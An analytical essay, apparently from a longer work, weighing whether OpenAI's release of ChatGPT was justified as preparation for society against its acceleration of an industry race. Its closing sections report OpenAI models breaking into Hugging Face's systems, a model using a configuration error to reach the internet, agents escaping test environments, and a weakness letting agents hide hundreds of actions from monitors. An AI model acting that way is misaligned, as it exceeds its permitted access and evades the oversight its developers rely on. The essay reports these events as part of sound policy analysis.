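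The other case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 with a 244-page report but did not release to the public. According to DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic gave the model to selected technology companies so that they could strengthen their defences before attackers had anything similar. This was practical adaptation, and the public learned that the model existed without being able to use it. But by 2026 most people already knew what a chatbot was. In 2022, a long report on a model that few people could try might have attracted little attention, so a limited release of ChatGPT would still have needed to be large enough for the public to notice.

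### Why delay was easier for GPT-4

If OpenAI had delayed ChatGPT by six months, until the end of May 2023, the public could have taken notice of AI up to six months later. Another company's chatbot released in the meantime would have shortened that lag, but then OpenAI's delay would also have done less to prevent a race. Waiting would have given society more time to adapt only if it delayed dangerous AI by more than it delayed public notice. In November 2022, OpenAI could reasonably have been unsure whether it would.

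Delaying GPT-4 would have deprived the public of much less. ChatGPT had already made people aware of AI, and they could have kept learning from it. They would have had to wait longer to try the stronger model, but they would have had more time to adapt if the delay had slowed competition.

OpenAI could answer that delaying GPT-4 would have left people using a less safe model. It reported that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for content that OpenAI's rules forbid. This is a fair point, but some of the improvement came from safety training, which OpenAI could have tried to apply to GPT-3.5 too.

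OpenAI could also say that it had already waited for months, and that Google and Microsoft were now competing whatever it did. But the forecasters predicted that another six months would still help. They may have been wrong, and the benefit may have been too small to justify making OpenAI's customers wait. But OpenAI had asked for their advice and had itself named the harm they thought a delay would reduce, so it should have told the public why it went ahead, and it didn't. This makes it easier to show that OpenAI took too little care to avoid acceleration with GPT-4 than with ChatGPT, even though ChatGPT probably did more to start the race.

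## Whether the gain in preparation was in proportion to the harm

OpenAI could have released ChatGPT with more care, but under Mangan's fourth condition, even a careful release would have been wrong if the danger it added was too great for the good it could do. The good is mainly the extra preparation that the public and governments gained because OpenAI released ChatGPT when it did, and the harm is the danger that faster competition added.

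### What OpenAI could reasonably expect

Whether a risk is proportionate depends on what the person taking it could reasonably expect at the time. Driving home drunk is a disproportionate risk even if the driver meets nobody on the road, while giving a child a recommended vaccine is not, even if the child is one of the very few who react badly. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT should therefore be judged by what the company could reasonably expect on 30 November 2022. A good law in 2025 or an accident in 2026 cannot by itself show whether the release was justified.

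Outcomes are still evidence, because they can reveal facts that a careful person could have found beforehand. Google's quick reaction to ChatGPT showed how much its managers thought they had to lose, and OpenAI could have worked that out from Google's dependence on search. What happened to American AI policy after the 2024 election is weaker evidence, since nobody could have predicted it two years earlier. But OpenAI should have expected that some new rules would not last.

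OpenAI's defenders can't count the wide public warning as an expected benefit while treating the large race as bad luck, because both came from the chatbot's unexpected popularity. They say that OpenAI couldn't have foreseen the race because its staff expected at most 100,000 users in the first week. But a chatbot with so few users wouldn't have alerted many parliaments either, so if OpenAI expected a launch that small, it also expected to give only a minor warning. A fair comparison weighs the warning against the race for the small launch OpenAI expected, and separately for the large launch it thought unlikely.

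OpenAI could also expect people to find ChatGPT useful, which counts in favour of releasing it. But a later or smaller release would mostly have delayed that benefit, and the benefit has little to do with protecting anyone.

### What governments did after ChatGPT

Lawmaking is an incomplete measure of preparation, since it leaves out changes such as teachers revising their homework. But Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies adapt partly by themselves and usually do better with deliberate planning, so lawmaking is still a reasonable place to look. Pedestrian deaths, for example, fell partly because people took more care when crossing the road, but also because of speed limits and safety campaigns.

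Legislators paid more attention to AI. *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, reports that 18 witnesses appeared at AI hearings in the US Congress in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The institute considers the jump consistent with generative AI reaching the mainstream in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, though the figures can't show that ChatGPT caused it. Industry's share of the witnesses rose from 13 per cent in the Congress that began in 2017 to 37 per cent in the one that began in 2025, while the academic share fell from 26 to 15 per cent. Some of the new attention therefore consisted of legislators listening to AI companies.

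Elsewhere the trend is harder to connect with one product. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* counts 1,557 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2023 and 1,889 in 2024. But the number had been growing since 2016, so ChatGPT can explain only part of the growth.

The European Union's AI Act is the best documented case. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 as a law about uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, not the models underneath. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, says critics noticed this gap in August 2021. Member states discussed it from that November, and by late 2022 they had agreed that providers of general-purpose systems should have some duties. In his view, the problem was already known and ChatGPT made it "politically impossible to ignore". Uuk works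 for the Future of Life Institute and helped shape these provisions, so he has a reason to stress how early people like him saw the gap. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, put more weight on how ChatGPT's popularity surprised legislators in 2023.

In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a layered set of rules for general-purpose models, and its *Artificial intelligence act* names ChatGPT as an example of what they cover. Negotiators settled the final version that December. All providers must document their models, and those with the most powerful ones must also test them, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattack. OpenAI said early release would make this kind of preparation possible, and ChatGPT probably made the rules stronger.

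Two other measures of 2023 are linked to ChatGPT mainly by their timing. In October, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of advanced models to report to the government and started work on marking AI-generated content. In November, Britain and the United States set up the first AI safety institutes, following the first international summit on AI safety. Both measures dealt with the sort of model that ChatGPT had made famous, and neither government had done anything similar before. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and told agencies to remove obstacles to AI development instead.

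American states then did most of the legislating. Stanford HAI counts fewer than 10 state AI laws in 2020 and 150 in 2025. These totals depend heavily on how an AI law is defined. For 2024, Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2025) gives 131 laws, while *2025 State of State AI Policy*, from the tracking service MultiState.ai, gives 99. Stanford's researchers also warn that one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones.

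A few of the state laws do address powerful AI. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of large models to disclose their safety procedures, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Other state laws are more closely connected to ChatGPT but less convincing as benefits. Since January 2026, California has required companies that offer companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to an AI and to have procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts. California would have had little need for this law if chatbots had not become so popular. The law reduces a harm that products like ChatGPT brought with them, so it shouldn't count as a gain from ChatGPT's release.

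Some states also pulled back from regulating AI. Texas removed most duties on private companies from a law that took effect in January 2026, and Colorado postponed the main deadlines in its AI law to mid-2026. In December 2025, the White House ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### OpenAI's part in shaping the rules

Regulation was part of the good that OpenAI promised, so the comparison of gain and harm should include OpenAI's own influence on regulation. Documents that Time magazine obtained from the European Commission show that three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*). The employees worried that the AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as "high risk", a category with strict duties on transparency and human oversight.

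In September 2022 OpenAI followed this up with a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways. OpenAI opposed an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk for producing text or images that people could mistake for human work, and thought labelling rules would be enough. It asked for exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions, or writing exam questions for a person to check. It also made one plainly sensible request, to be able to update a system for safety reasons without first waiting for a long official assessment.

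The text that Parliament approved in June 2023 didn't include the amendment. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights. This doesn't prove that OpenAI's paper caused the omission, because Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes and officials may simply have found the arguments convincing. OpenAI said that policymakers had asked for its comments.

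The timing of the paper matters more than its result. OpenAI sent it about two months before launching ChatGPT, so when it decided on the launch, it knew it was asking Europe for lighter rules on that kind of product. A company that is arguing against strict regulation can't reasonably count it among the benefits it expects from a release, though it can count the rules it was prepared to accept.

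Those rules were not trivial. In May 2023 Altman told Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to withdraw the licence. Parliament added a separate category to the AI Act for *foundation models*, powerful systems trained on large amounts of data, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that the company supported it. OpenAI also signed the voluntary code of practice that the EU published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the Act, while Meta refused. But in May 2023 Altman also said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon took this back.

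OpenAI seems to have preferred strict rules for future systems to strict rules for the ones it was selling. That suited its business, but it also follows from its view that weak systems are fairly safe and strong ones may not be. The licensing proposal addressed the more serious danger, from strong systems. Given its lobbying, OpenAI could claim to have expected less regulation to result from the release, but it could still claim to have expected some.

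### Evidence that the launch quickened competition

The clearest evidence of faster competition comes from Google. *Google calls in help from Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, a January 2023 New York Times report reprinted in Deccan Herald, describes an internal presentation. The article reports that Google's senior review panel for new technology met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and that the company planned to show more than 20 new products that year, along with a search engine with a chatbot.

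Google still prioritized accuracy and safety for its search chatbot, but it set a "lower bar" for other products, where it would try to curb problems such as hate speech and misinformation rather than prevent them. A forum post, *Google will recalibrate the risk of releasing AI*, quotes further details from the same report. Google's fast-track review, called the "Green Lane", pushed the employees who check for fairness and ethics to approve products sooner. Development teams would find ways to review their own work, and Google would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted.

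This is good evidence that safety standards fell, because it comes from Google's own plans and describes a change in the rules, not just the mood. Meta was under similar pressure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) carried an article based on interviews with six current and former employees of the two companies. One of them said staff at Meta had shared memos urging faster approval of AI products.

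Google then acted on its plans. Shortly before opening Bard to the public in March 2023, it asked employees to test the chatbot. One tester called it "a pathological liar", and another found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, according to Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Google launched Bard anyway, and 18 current and former workers said the company was giving its ethical commitments less priority. In another reprint, The Star's *Google's rush to win in AI led to ethical lapses, employees say* (2023), employees recalled that before ChatGPT, Google had been cautious about putting such technology into its main products.

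However, the reviews that Google shortened were mostly about offensive, false or unfair output. A company that hurries such reviews may later hurry tests for more dangerous abilities, but the reports don't show that Google did. The 20 new products also weren't all steps towards AGI, since they included a wallpaper maker for phones and a tool for viewing shoes in 3D. Some of the products must have been in development before November 2022, because the two weeks before the meeting would usually be too short to invent them.

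There is less evidence that companies shortened the time between releases. *A law for foundation models*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, blames ChatGPT for a global race with almost weekly announcements of new models and applications. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, calls the competition a "race to the bottom" in an article on the institute's website. Frequent announcements show that companies were in a hurry to publish, but not that anyone trained a better model sooner.

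Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. That is 14 times what the country's public bodies spent on AI contracts and grants in the twelve years to 2024. Private investment in AI is therefore far larger than public spending on AI of any sort, let alone public spending on protection from it. But the 2025 total, from three years after ChatGPT's launch, doesn't show how much of the investment ChatGPT attracted.

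### How many weeks the release may have cost

Few people have tried to estimate how much time society lost to the race. The most detailed attempt is in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published on 25 January 2023. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which OpenAI used for ChatGPT, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Christiano was defending his own work on the method, so he had some reason to prefer a low estimate.

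One critic thought ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have. The critic guessed that total investment in AI would be between $200 billion and $500 billion in 2023, which made the increase 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano accepted this figure given such a broad definition of investment, and guessed that an increase of that size would bring AGI forward by a week or two. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because the new money would go more directly into building AGI than most AI investment did, and because there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race far worse.

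These are guesses, and Christiano said he had not thought about his for long. They also depend on total spending, which is uncertain. Another commenter calculated that if four large companies each spent $50 billion, each would have to employ about 55,000 people on AI, which seemed far too many. If the true total was smaller, the same $10 billion was a larger share of it and would have sped things up more. Still, well-informed people made these estimates within a few months of the launch, so the estimates are better evidence of what OpenAI could have expected than anything people wrote after seeing the race develop.

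Christiano also thought ChatGPT had such an effect because language models were already much better than people realised. He thought the public would have found this out anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out, which was about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If he was right, OpenAI made the public notice about 15 weeks sooner, and the adaptation window grew only if dangerous AI was brought forward by less than that. The table combines the 15 weeks with both sets of estimates. Its last column counts early weeks at half their value, as in the earlier invented example.

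| AGI arrives sooner by | Change in the adaptation window | Change if early weeks count half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week (Christiano's low estimate) | 14 weeks longer | 6.5 weeks longer |
| 4 weeks (Christiano's high estimate) | 11 weeks longer | 3.5 weeks longer |
| 8 weeks (the critic's low estimate) | 7 weeks longer | 0.5 weeks shorter |
| 16 weeks (the critic's high estimate) | 1 week shorter | 8.5 weeks shorter |

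By Christiano's figures, the release gave society slightly more time, while by the critic's it probably gave less useful time. Neither effect is large. The table also leaves out the other part of acceleration, weaker safety standards, which could make AI more dangerous whenever it arrives. That may be why Christiano, despite his low estimate, thought it reasonable to consider the release "a really destructive decision".

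The 15 weeks also affect how much of the AI Act can be credited to ChatGPT. If the public had first taken notice in March 2023, the European Parliament would still have had three months before it adopted its position and nine before negotiators settled the law. It could probably have written much the same rules. A delay until 2024 would have done far more harm, because the negotiations would have been over. The AI Act is therefore a good reason not to keep language models secret for years, but it does little to justify releasing one in November rather than the following spring.

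### The problem of attribution

Nobody can check these estimates, because we can't observe what would have happened if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Other companies were already releasing or testing chatbots. Deccan Herald mentions that You.com and Perplexity offered search through a chatbot by January 2023, though both had far smaller audiences than ChatGPT. Google was also testing its own chatbot with employees and a small number of outsiders.

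Besides ChatGPT, people credit AI investment to the existence of OpenAI, decisions at Google and Microsoft, GPT-3 and the underlying method that all these models share. Christiano objected that if each is given a large share of the credit, the shares add up to far more than the whole. He later conceded that this was partly a mistake. When many independent causes push a total up or down, they partly cancel out, so their separate effects can add up to much more than the usual variation in the total. For example, a hundred independent causes that each typically move investment by $10 billion either way would together typically move it by only $100 billion, not $1,000 billion. A $10 billion effect from ChatGPT is therefore quite possible, even though many other causes mattered.

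The benefits and the harm are also hard to separate because public excitement caused both. It gave legislators a reason to act and Google a reason to hurry. The race then affected regulation. Christiano's critic feared that regulation would be much harder once both Microsoft and Google were committed to AI. Another commenter expected it to be easier, since large companies often welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and a frightened public might demand them. Regulation may have become harder in the United States and easier in the European Union.

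We can at least apply the same standard to the benefit and the harm. Someone who credits ChatGPT with Britain's safety institute because the institute opened a year later should also blame ChatGPT for Google's fast-track review, which followed within weeks and which employees linked directly to ChatGPT. By that standard, the evidence for the harm is somewhat better, because it comes from inside the companies and includes explicit references to ChatGPT. The evidence for the benefit is strong only for the AI Act, and work on the Act had begun before ChatGPT existed.

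### Whether preparation has kept up

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but Uuk notes that the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. From that date it could demand changes to a model, take it off the market or fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Companies have until August 2027 to make their older models comply. By 2026 the EU's AI Office had more than 125 employees and a panel of 60 independent experts to advise it.

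These are real achievements, but they came late. By the time Europe's main enforcement powers took effect, more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, Anthropic was already keeping its Mythos model from the public, and an OpenAI model had broken into another company's systems. Even Altman was saying society might need more time. He has an interest in seeming responsible, but he had little to gain by exaggerating how unprepared society was, because doing so cast doubt on a policy he had called one of OpenAI's best decisions.

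So preparation has not kept up. Society might have been even less ready without the release, but the slow progress suggests that early notice helps less than OpenAI hoped. If more than three years of public experience produced one enforceable European law, some useful institutes and an American order that lasted 15 months, another 15 weeks probably added little. OpenAI could have suspected this in 2022, because the EU had already spent more than a year discussing general-purpose AI without finishing its rules, and OpenAI had taken part in the discussion.

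### The assumptions that decide the verdict

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) presents an economic model of when early release is worthwhile. In the model, two companies each decide whether to release an AI product now or later. An unsafe product can cause a catastrophe, and its maker pays for only part of the damage. Releasing the product now reveals whether it is safe, and the company can withdraw it if it is not. A company that waits can run private tests, but the results may be wrong.

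If the private tests are perfect, nobody learns anything extra from an early release. The companies would then do best together by waiting, provided they expect an early release to lose money on average, as the model assumes. But each may still release early for fear that the other will take its customers. If the tests are poor, both companies may instead wait too long, each hoping to learn from the other's release. This second result supports OpenAI's claim that laboratory tests miss a lot and that somebody has to go first.

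But in the model, withdrawing a product ends the harm. That is roughly true of a chatbot's own faults, since OpenAI could have switched ChatGPT off if it had proved dangerous to use. Switching it off would not have ended the race, though, because Google would still have known that millions of people wanted a chatbot. Even with this assumption, the three economists find that when the possible harm to society is large, it is best if neither company releases early, unless the later period matters sufficiently more than the first. OpenAI's supporters may think it does, since they value early experience mainly as preparation for much more powerful AI.

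The model also helps explain why a company's opinion about proportionality deserves some suspicion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product would earn its maker 1 and benefit its users by 2 if it is safe, but would cause 10 in damage if it is not, of which the company would bear 1. The company takes into account a third of the possible benefit but a tenth of the possible harm, so it may sincerely conclude that the risk is worth taking when the public would not.

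Even with stakes this large, the answer depends on whether the release increased or reduced the useful time society had to prepare, and on how much it weakened safety standards. If losing a month of preparation raised the chance of human extinction by only one in ten thousand, the expected loss would be about 800,000 lives, which would far outweigh the benefits of any chatbot. But gaining a month would save as many lives in expectation. In November 2022, nobody could have been confident about the release's effect on preparation time or on safety standards.

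The release was proportionate if it brought dangerous AI only a few weeks closer, if governments could turn early notice into real protection, and if the companies' hurry caused only the kinds of faults found in ordinary products. OpenAI's case is also stronger if the alternative was years of secrecy, because the public would then have learned about AI too late to influence the first major law. Someone could reasonably have believed all this in 2022.

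The harm from the release was out of proportion to the gain in preparation if the critic's estimate of the lost time is closer to the truth, or if the habits Google adopted for chatbots spread to the testing of more dangerous systems. The release also looks worse to anyone who is as cautious as the scientist in Douglas's example.

Compared with years of secrecy, releasing ChatGPT was a defensible gamble, though not clearly a good one. Opening it to everyone at once is harder to defend, because a release to a limited number of users would still have given society most of the warning. The added danger from admitting millions of people so quickly was probably out of proportion to the added preparation.

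## Whether the protective intention was sincere and decisive

A company that opens its chatbot to far more people than it needs to may still sincerely want to prepare them for what is coming. OpenAI's sincerity involves three questions:

1. Did the company believe that early release would give society time to adapt?
2. Did that belief help to move it to release ChatGPT?
3. Would it have released ChatGPT without that belief?

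Suppose a landlord fits smoke alarms in his flats. He knows that alarms save lives, but if he fits them only because his insurer offers a discount, that knowledge was not his reason. If he cared about both the discount and his tenants, we can still ask whether he would have fitted them for the discount alone. He might truthfully tell his tenants that he was thinking of their safety, even if he would have fitted the alarms anyway.

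The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can have beliefs and aims of its own, even if most of its members don't share them, as long as it has settled ways of forming them, keeps them reasonably consistent and acts on them. Suppose three managers vote to launch a chatbot, one to collect feedback, one to get ahead of a rival and one to prepare the public. The company clearly intends to launch, but we can't learn its reason from the vote. We have to look at the policies it had already adopted, what its leaders told the staff and how it carried out the decision.

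### What OpenAI wrote before the race

OpenAI's statements from before the race are better evidence than its later ones, because it did not yet have to explain its part in a race. In 2019 it said it was releasing GPT-2 in stages partly to give people time. On 3 March 2022, almost nine months before ChatGPT, OpenAI wrote in its post on lessons from deployment that first-hand experience of advanced systems was "invaluable for understanding their capabilities and implications". It also announced research into how its coding models might affect jobs, so that governments could respond with suitable policies.

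In the post, OpenAI was already connecting release with public understanding and policy, and it repeated its charter's concern about a late-stage race. But this was not quite the 2023 argument, because OpenAI did not claim that society needed time, and it was addressing researchers and software developers more than the general public.

Eight employees wrote the post, including Brundage and Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's research on making AI follow human intentions. Safety was their job, so they had little reason to invent a concern for it. Their sincerity doesn't prove the company's, but they thanked Altman and Brockman, among others, for comments, so the leadership probably knew the argument.

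The launch post for ChatGPT has a section headed "Iterative deployment", so OpenAI did not add that label later. But in that section OpenAI wrote only about what it had learned, and hoped to learn, as a developer. A defender could say that OpenAI didn't need to restate every purpose of a policy each time it applied it, just as someone can run every morning for her health without thinking about her health on each run.

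This is a fair reply, but in its March 2022 policy OpenAI also listed "starting with a small user base" among its methods, to learn what it could before a larger launch. It noted that GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a close relative of ChatGPT, had both begun as private tests. ChatGPT was open to anyone in a supported country from the first day. OpenAI may have thought a private test unnecessary because developers were already using similar models, but if it was following habit, we would expect a smaller launch.

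OpenAI's preparations for the launch also suggest that it was not thinking much about society. If its main purpose had been to prepare the public, it would probably have told all its safety staff about the launch, and it might have written something for schools. The low guesses in the staff betting pool support this reading, although a launch that staff expected to be small could still have been one step in a larger plan.

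The fullest version of the argument, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, came twelve weeks after the November launch, when the company had critics to answer. It is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI intended at the launch than of what Altman believed by February. The draft that Altman showed to Soares made a bolder claim, which a company that wanted only good publicity could have kept.

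### Commercial reasons

OpenAI also had reasons to hurry that were unrelated to protecting anyone. Hao and Warzel reported in The Atlantic that after rumours spread that Anthropic was building a chatbot, OpenAI's executives decided to launch one within weeks.

In January 2023 Microsoft announced a new investment of several billion dollars in OpenAI, and on 1 February OpenAI introduced a paid version of ChatGPT for $20 a month. Both came after the launch, so they are no better evidence of OpenAI's motives than the February statement. OpenAI could hardly have planned a subscription business around a product it expected few people to use. But it was already selling access to its models and depended on Microsoft's computers, so it had commercial reasons to seek attention in November too.

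OpenAI's commercial reasons are hard to separate from its protective ones, because selling its systems was often also how it learned from them. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki described the company's second phase as when "we became a product company: deploying our systems, learning from how people used them". Safety work could also improve sales. In its March 2022 post, OpenAI reported that developers overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 models, although it had made InstructGPT for research on long-term safety and not for profit. When customers also want the safer product, we cannot tell from the decision to build it which motive was stronger.

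OpenAI knew that money could distort its judgment, and in February 2023 it pointed to two protections in its structure. It capped investors' returns to reduce its incentive to release something catastrophically dangerous, and a non-profit governed the company and could override its commercial interests. Both protections existed before ChatGPT, which is some evidence that OpenAI's intention was sincere. In October 2025, however, OpenAI reorganised and removed the cap, though the non-profit kept control. OpenAI may have had good reasons to remove the cap, but it can no longer cite it as proof of its priorities.

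### Several motives at once

Most large decisions have several motives. One way to compare them is to ask whether the decision would have been the same without each motive if the others remained, and whether each would have been enough by itself. The answers below are estimates, since nobody outside OpenAI has published the discussions that led to the launch.

| Motive | Would OpenAI have launched ChatGPT without it? | Would it have been enough alone? |
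|---|---|---|
| Giving society time to adapt | Probably | For some release, though perhaps a smaller one |
| Learning from users | Perhaps, but with less reason to make it free | Probably |
| Keeping ahead of rivals | Probably, but later | Perhaps |

The launch would probably have gone ahead even if nobody at OpenAI had cared about giving society time to adapt, because the company would still have wanted feedback for its next model and Anthropic would still have had a chatbot. If OpenAI had cared only about adaptation, its record of defending staged release since 2019 suggests that it would still have released something. But it would have had no reason to rush, and might have started with a waiting list, as it did for GPT-3.

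OpenAI already had GPT-4 when it released ChatGPT on a weaker model, GPT-3.5. That choice is consistent with wanting to give society time to adapt through gradual releases, but also with being in a hurry, because GPT-3.5 was ready and GPT-4 still needed months of work.

A motive can also contribute to a decision that would have been the same without it. When two ropes hold up a lamp, both can carry weight even if either would be enough alone. The wish to prepare society may have contributed to the launch in this way, by making colleagues more willing to agree to it or by quietening doubts about it.

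OpenAI therefore probably believed its protective argument, and the argument probably helped shape the policy that led to ChatGPT. But OpenAI probably would have launched ChatGPT that November without it. This last judgment is the least certain, and a few internal messages from autumn 2022 could overturn it.

People tend to examine an argument less carefully when it supports what they already want to do, so OpenAI could have sincerely believed its argument for releasing products partly because it was convenient. The belief is easier to trust if it sometimes led the company to do things it would rather not have done.

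### Signals that cost something

CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Toner, offers a way to look for such actions. A costly signal is informative because an insincere sender would be less willing to pay for it. The three researchers describe four ways in which a signal can be costly:

- *Tying hands* means making a public commitment that will damage the sender's reputation if she breaks it.
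- *Sunk costs* are those the sender accepts from the start, such as building a large facility to test AI models.
- *Installment costs* fall due over time, as they did for Anthropic when it held back Claude.
- *Reducible costs* fall at the start, but the sender can recover some of them later, depending on what she does. One example is investment in models whose workings are easier to understand, which may later make better products.

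The last two come from the political scientist Kai Quek. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) tested all four in experiments and found that each could make a sender more credible if the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low. Quek was studying relations between states, so his results may not carry over to companies. If they do, a low-cost public promise should not persuade anyone that OpenAI will slow down.

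By this measure, the months OpenAI spent on GPT-4's safety are its best evidence from the period, although it needed some of that work anyway to make a product it could sell. It gave up revenue an earlier release would have earned, while rumours of a rival were circulating. In March 2022, OpenAI had predicted that more powerful systems would often take longer to make safe, "foreclosing immediate opportunities for profit", and had said it would invest in safety even then.

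The report that OpenAI published with GPT-4 was another signal of its commitment to safety, since it described dangerous things the model could do. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought the report impressed specialists but did less to convince others. The launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. Google and others had already responded to ChatGPT by speeding up their reviews, so people judged OpenAI more by that rush than by its careful report.

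This finding describes how people saw OpenAI, and they could have been wrong. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that not all signals are intentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to frighten Google, so Google's fright is poor evidence that OpenAI wanted a race.

However, unplanned signals have the advantage that nobody has polished them. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) distinguishes the "natural" signals that organisations give off in ordinary business from "artificial" ones such as agreeing to an audit. It also notes that a company always has a reason to seek the benefits of making a commitment without the burden of keeping it. The natural signal from November 2022 was the rapid launch of ChatGPT to everyone, without a safety report like GPT-4's. The CSET paper presumes that OpenAI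 thought such a report unnecessary because GPT-3.5 was already in wide use. That is reasonable if the danger is what a chatbot might say, but it suggests that OpenAI was not paying much attention to how a popular chatbot might affect the industry or society.

### The promise of 2023 and the conduct of 2026

OpenAI promised to change its deployment plans if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted, but for more than three years afterward there was little sign that it had changed them. Then, in July 2026, some of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others.

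In August OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, for more than two weeks and that its largest training run was still on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved researchers and computing power to safety work. According to 杨's *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, Altman said that no single event led to the decision, but that capabilities were rising faster than researchers had expected and several observations suggested that the models did not fully share their developers' aims. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that the company had tools to detect what a model was trying to do but had not used them in the test that led to the break-in, because it had underestimated the model.

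When OpenAI released Astra in early September, it restricted the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). That month Altman also endorsed a call to "pace the frontier" by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Altman promised to let outside evaluators work inside OpenAI, as Amodei had offered to do at Anthropic.

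A second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape its test environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI said none of the escape routes was easy to exploit without its monitors detecting it.

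Outside checks were less reassuring. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified this. Letting them in was still evidence that OpenAI was sincere, because it could expect them to find something embarrassing.

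OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, to have more time to meet its safety requirements. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) adds that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing whether to keep some future models inside the laboratories or to stop training more advanced ones. Neither company had decided to do either for its whole next generation of models.

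OpenAI gave something up when it changed its plans, but most of the changes were to training, while its promise was about deployment. Slowing training may do more to protect people, since it can delay dangerous AI rather than just conceal it. Still, deployment changed least. OpenAI released Astra about two weeks after announcing the first pause, and GPT-6.2 Astra arrived within weeks of the date planned for the model it had shelved.

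In 2023 OpenAI named an unsafe race as one of the dangers that might shift the balance, but it slowed down when its own models escaped from their tests, not when companies began to race. The 2026 record therefore supports its promise to respond to dangerous models much more than its promise to respond to competition.

By November OpenAI was treating competition as a problem it could not solve alone. It claimed in its 30 November essay that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The company said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards. The 11-day pause may well have hurt OpenAI's competitive position, but the company has an interest in stressing that harm while asking rivals to accept shared safety standards.

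In the essay, OpenAI makes one commitment that could put it at a disadvantage. It will publish its models' progress on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although this information is commercially sensitive. It has yet to define the other limits. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, called the essay "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh, because OpenAI did suggest that developers should have to show they can monitor a model before they pass the first threshold. But Anthropic took a more definite step at about the same time, delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to 24.kg's *OpenAI и Anthropic предложили притормозить гонку за сверхинтеллектом*.

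If OpenAI does start to keep its strongest models in the laboratory, it will face a conflict within its own policy, because the public can't adapt by using models that the company thinks are too dangerous to release. Exame reports that Anthropic has warned that keeping a model inside the company does not remove the danger. OpenAI would then have to prepare society in some other way, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Whether it did so would be a good test of how much it values adaptation when it has no product to sell.

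### Late restraint as evidence of earlier motives

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 do not prove that it meant well all along, because a company with purely commercial motives would probably have paused too. OpenAI's models had broken into another business, and the company had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Any firm in that position would worry about lawsuits, regulators and customers.

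As an invented example, suppose someone thinks it 50 per cent likely that a wish to protect society motivated OpenAI in 2022. She estimates that a protective company would be 90 per cent likely to pause after such a break-in, and a purely commercial one 80 per cent likely. Learning about the pause should then raise her confidence in the protective motive from 50 per cent to about 53 per cent.

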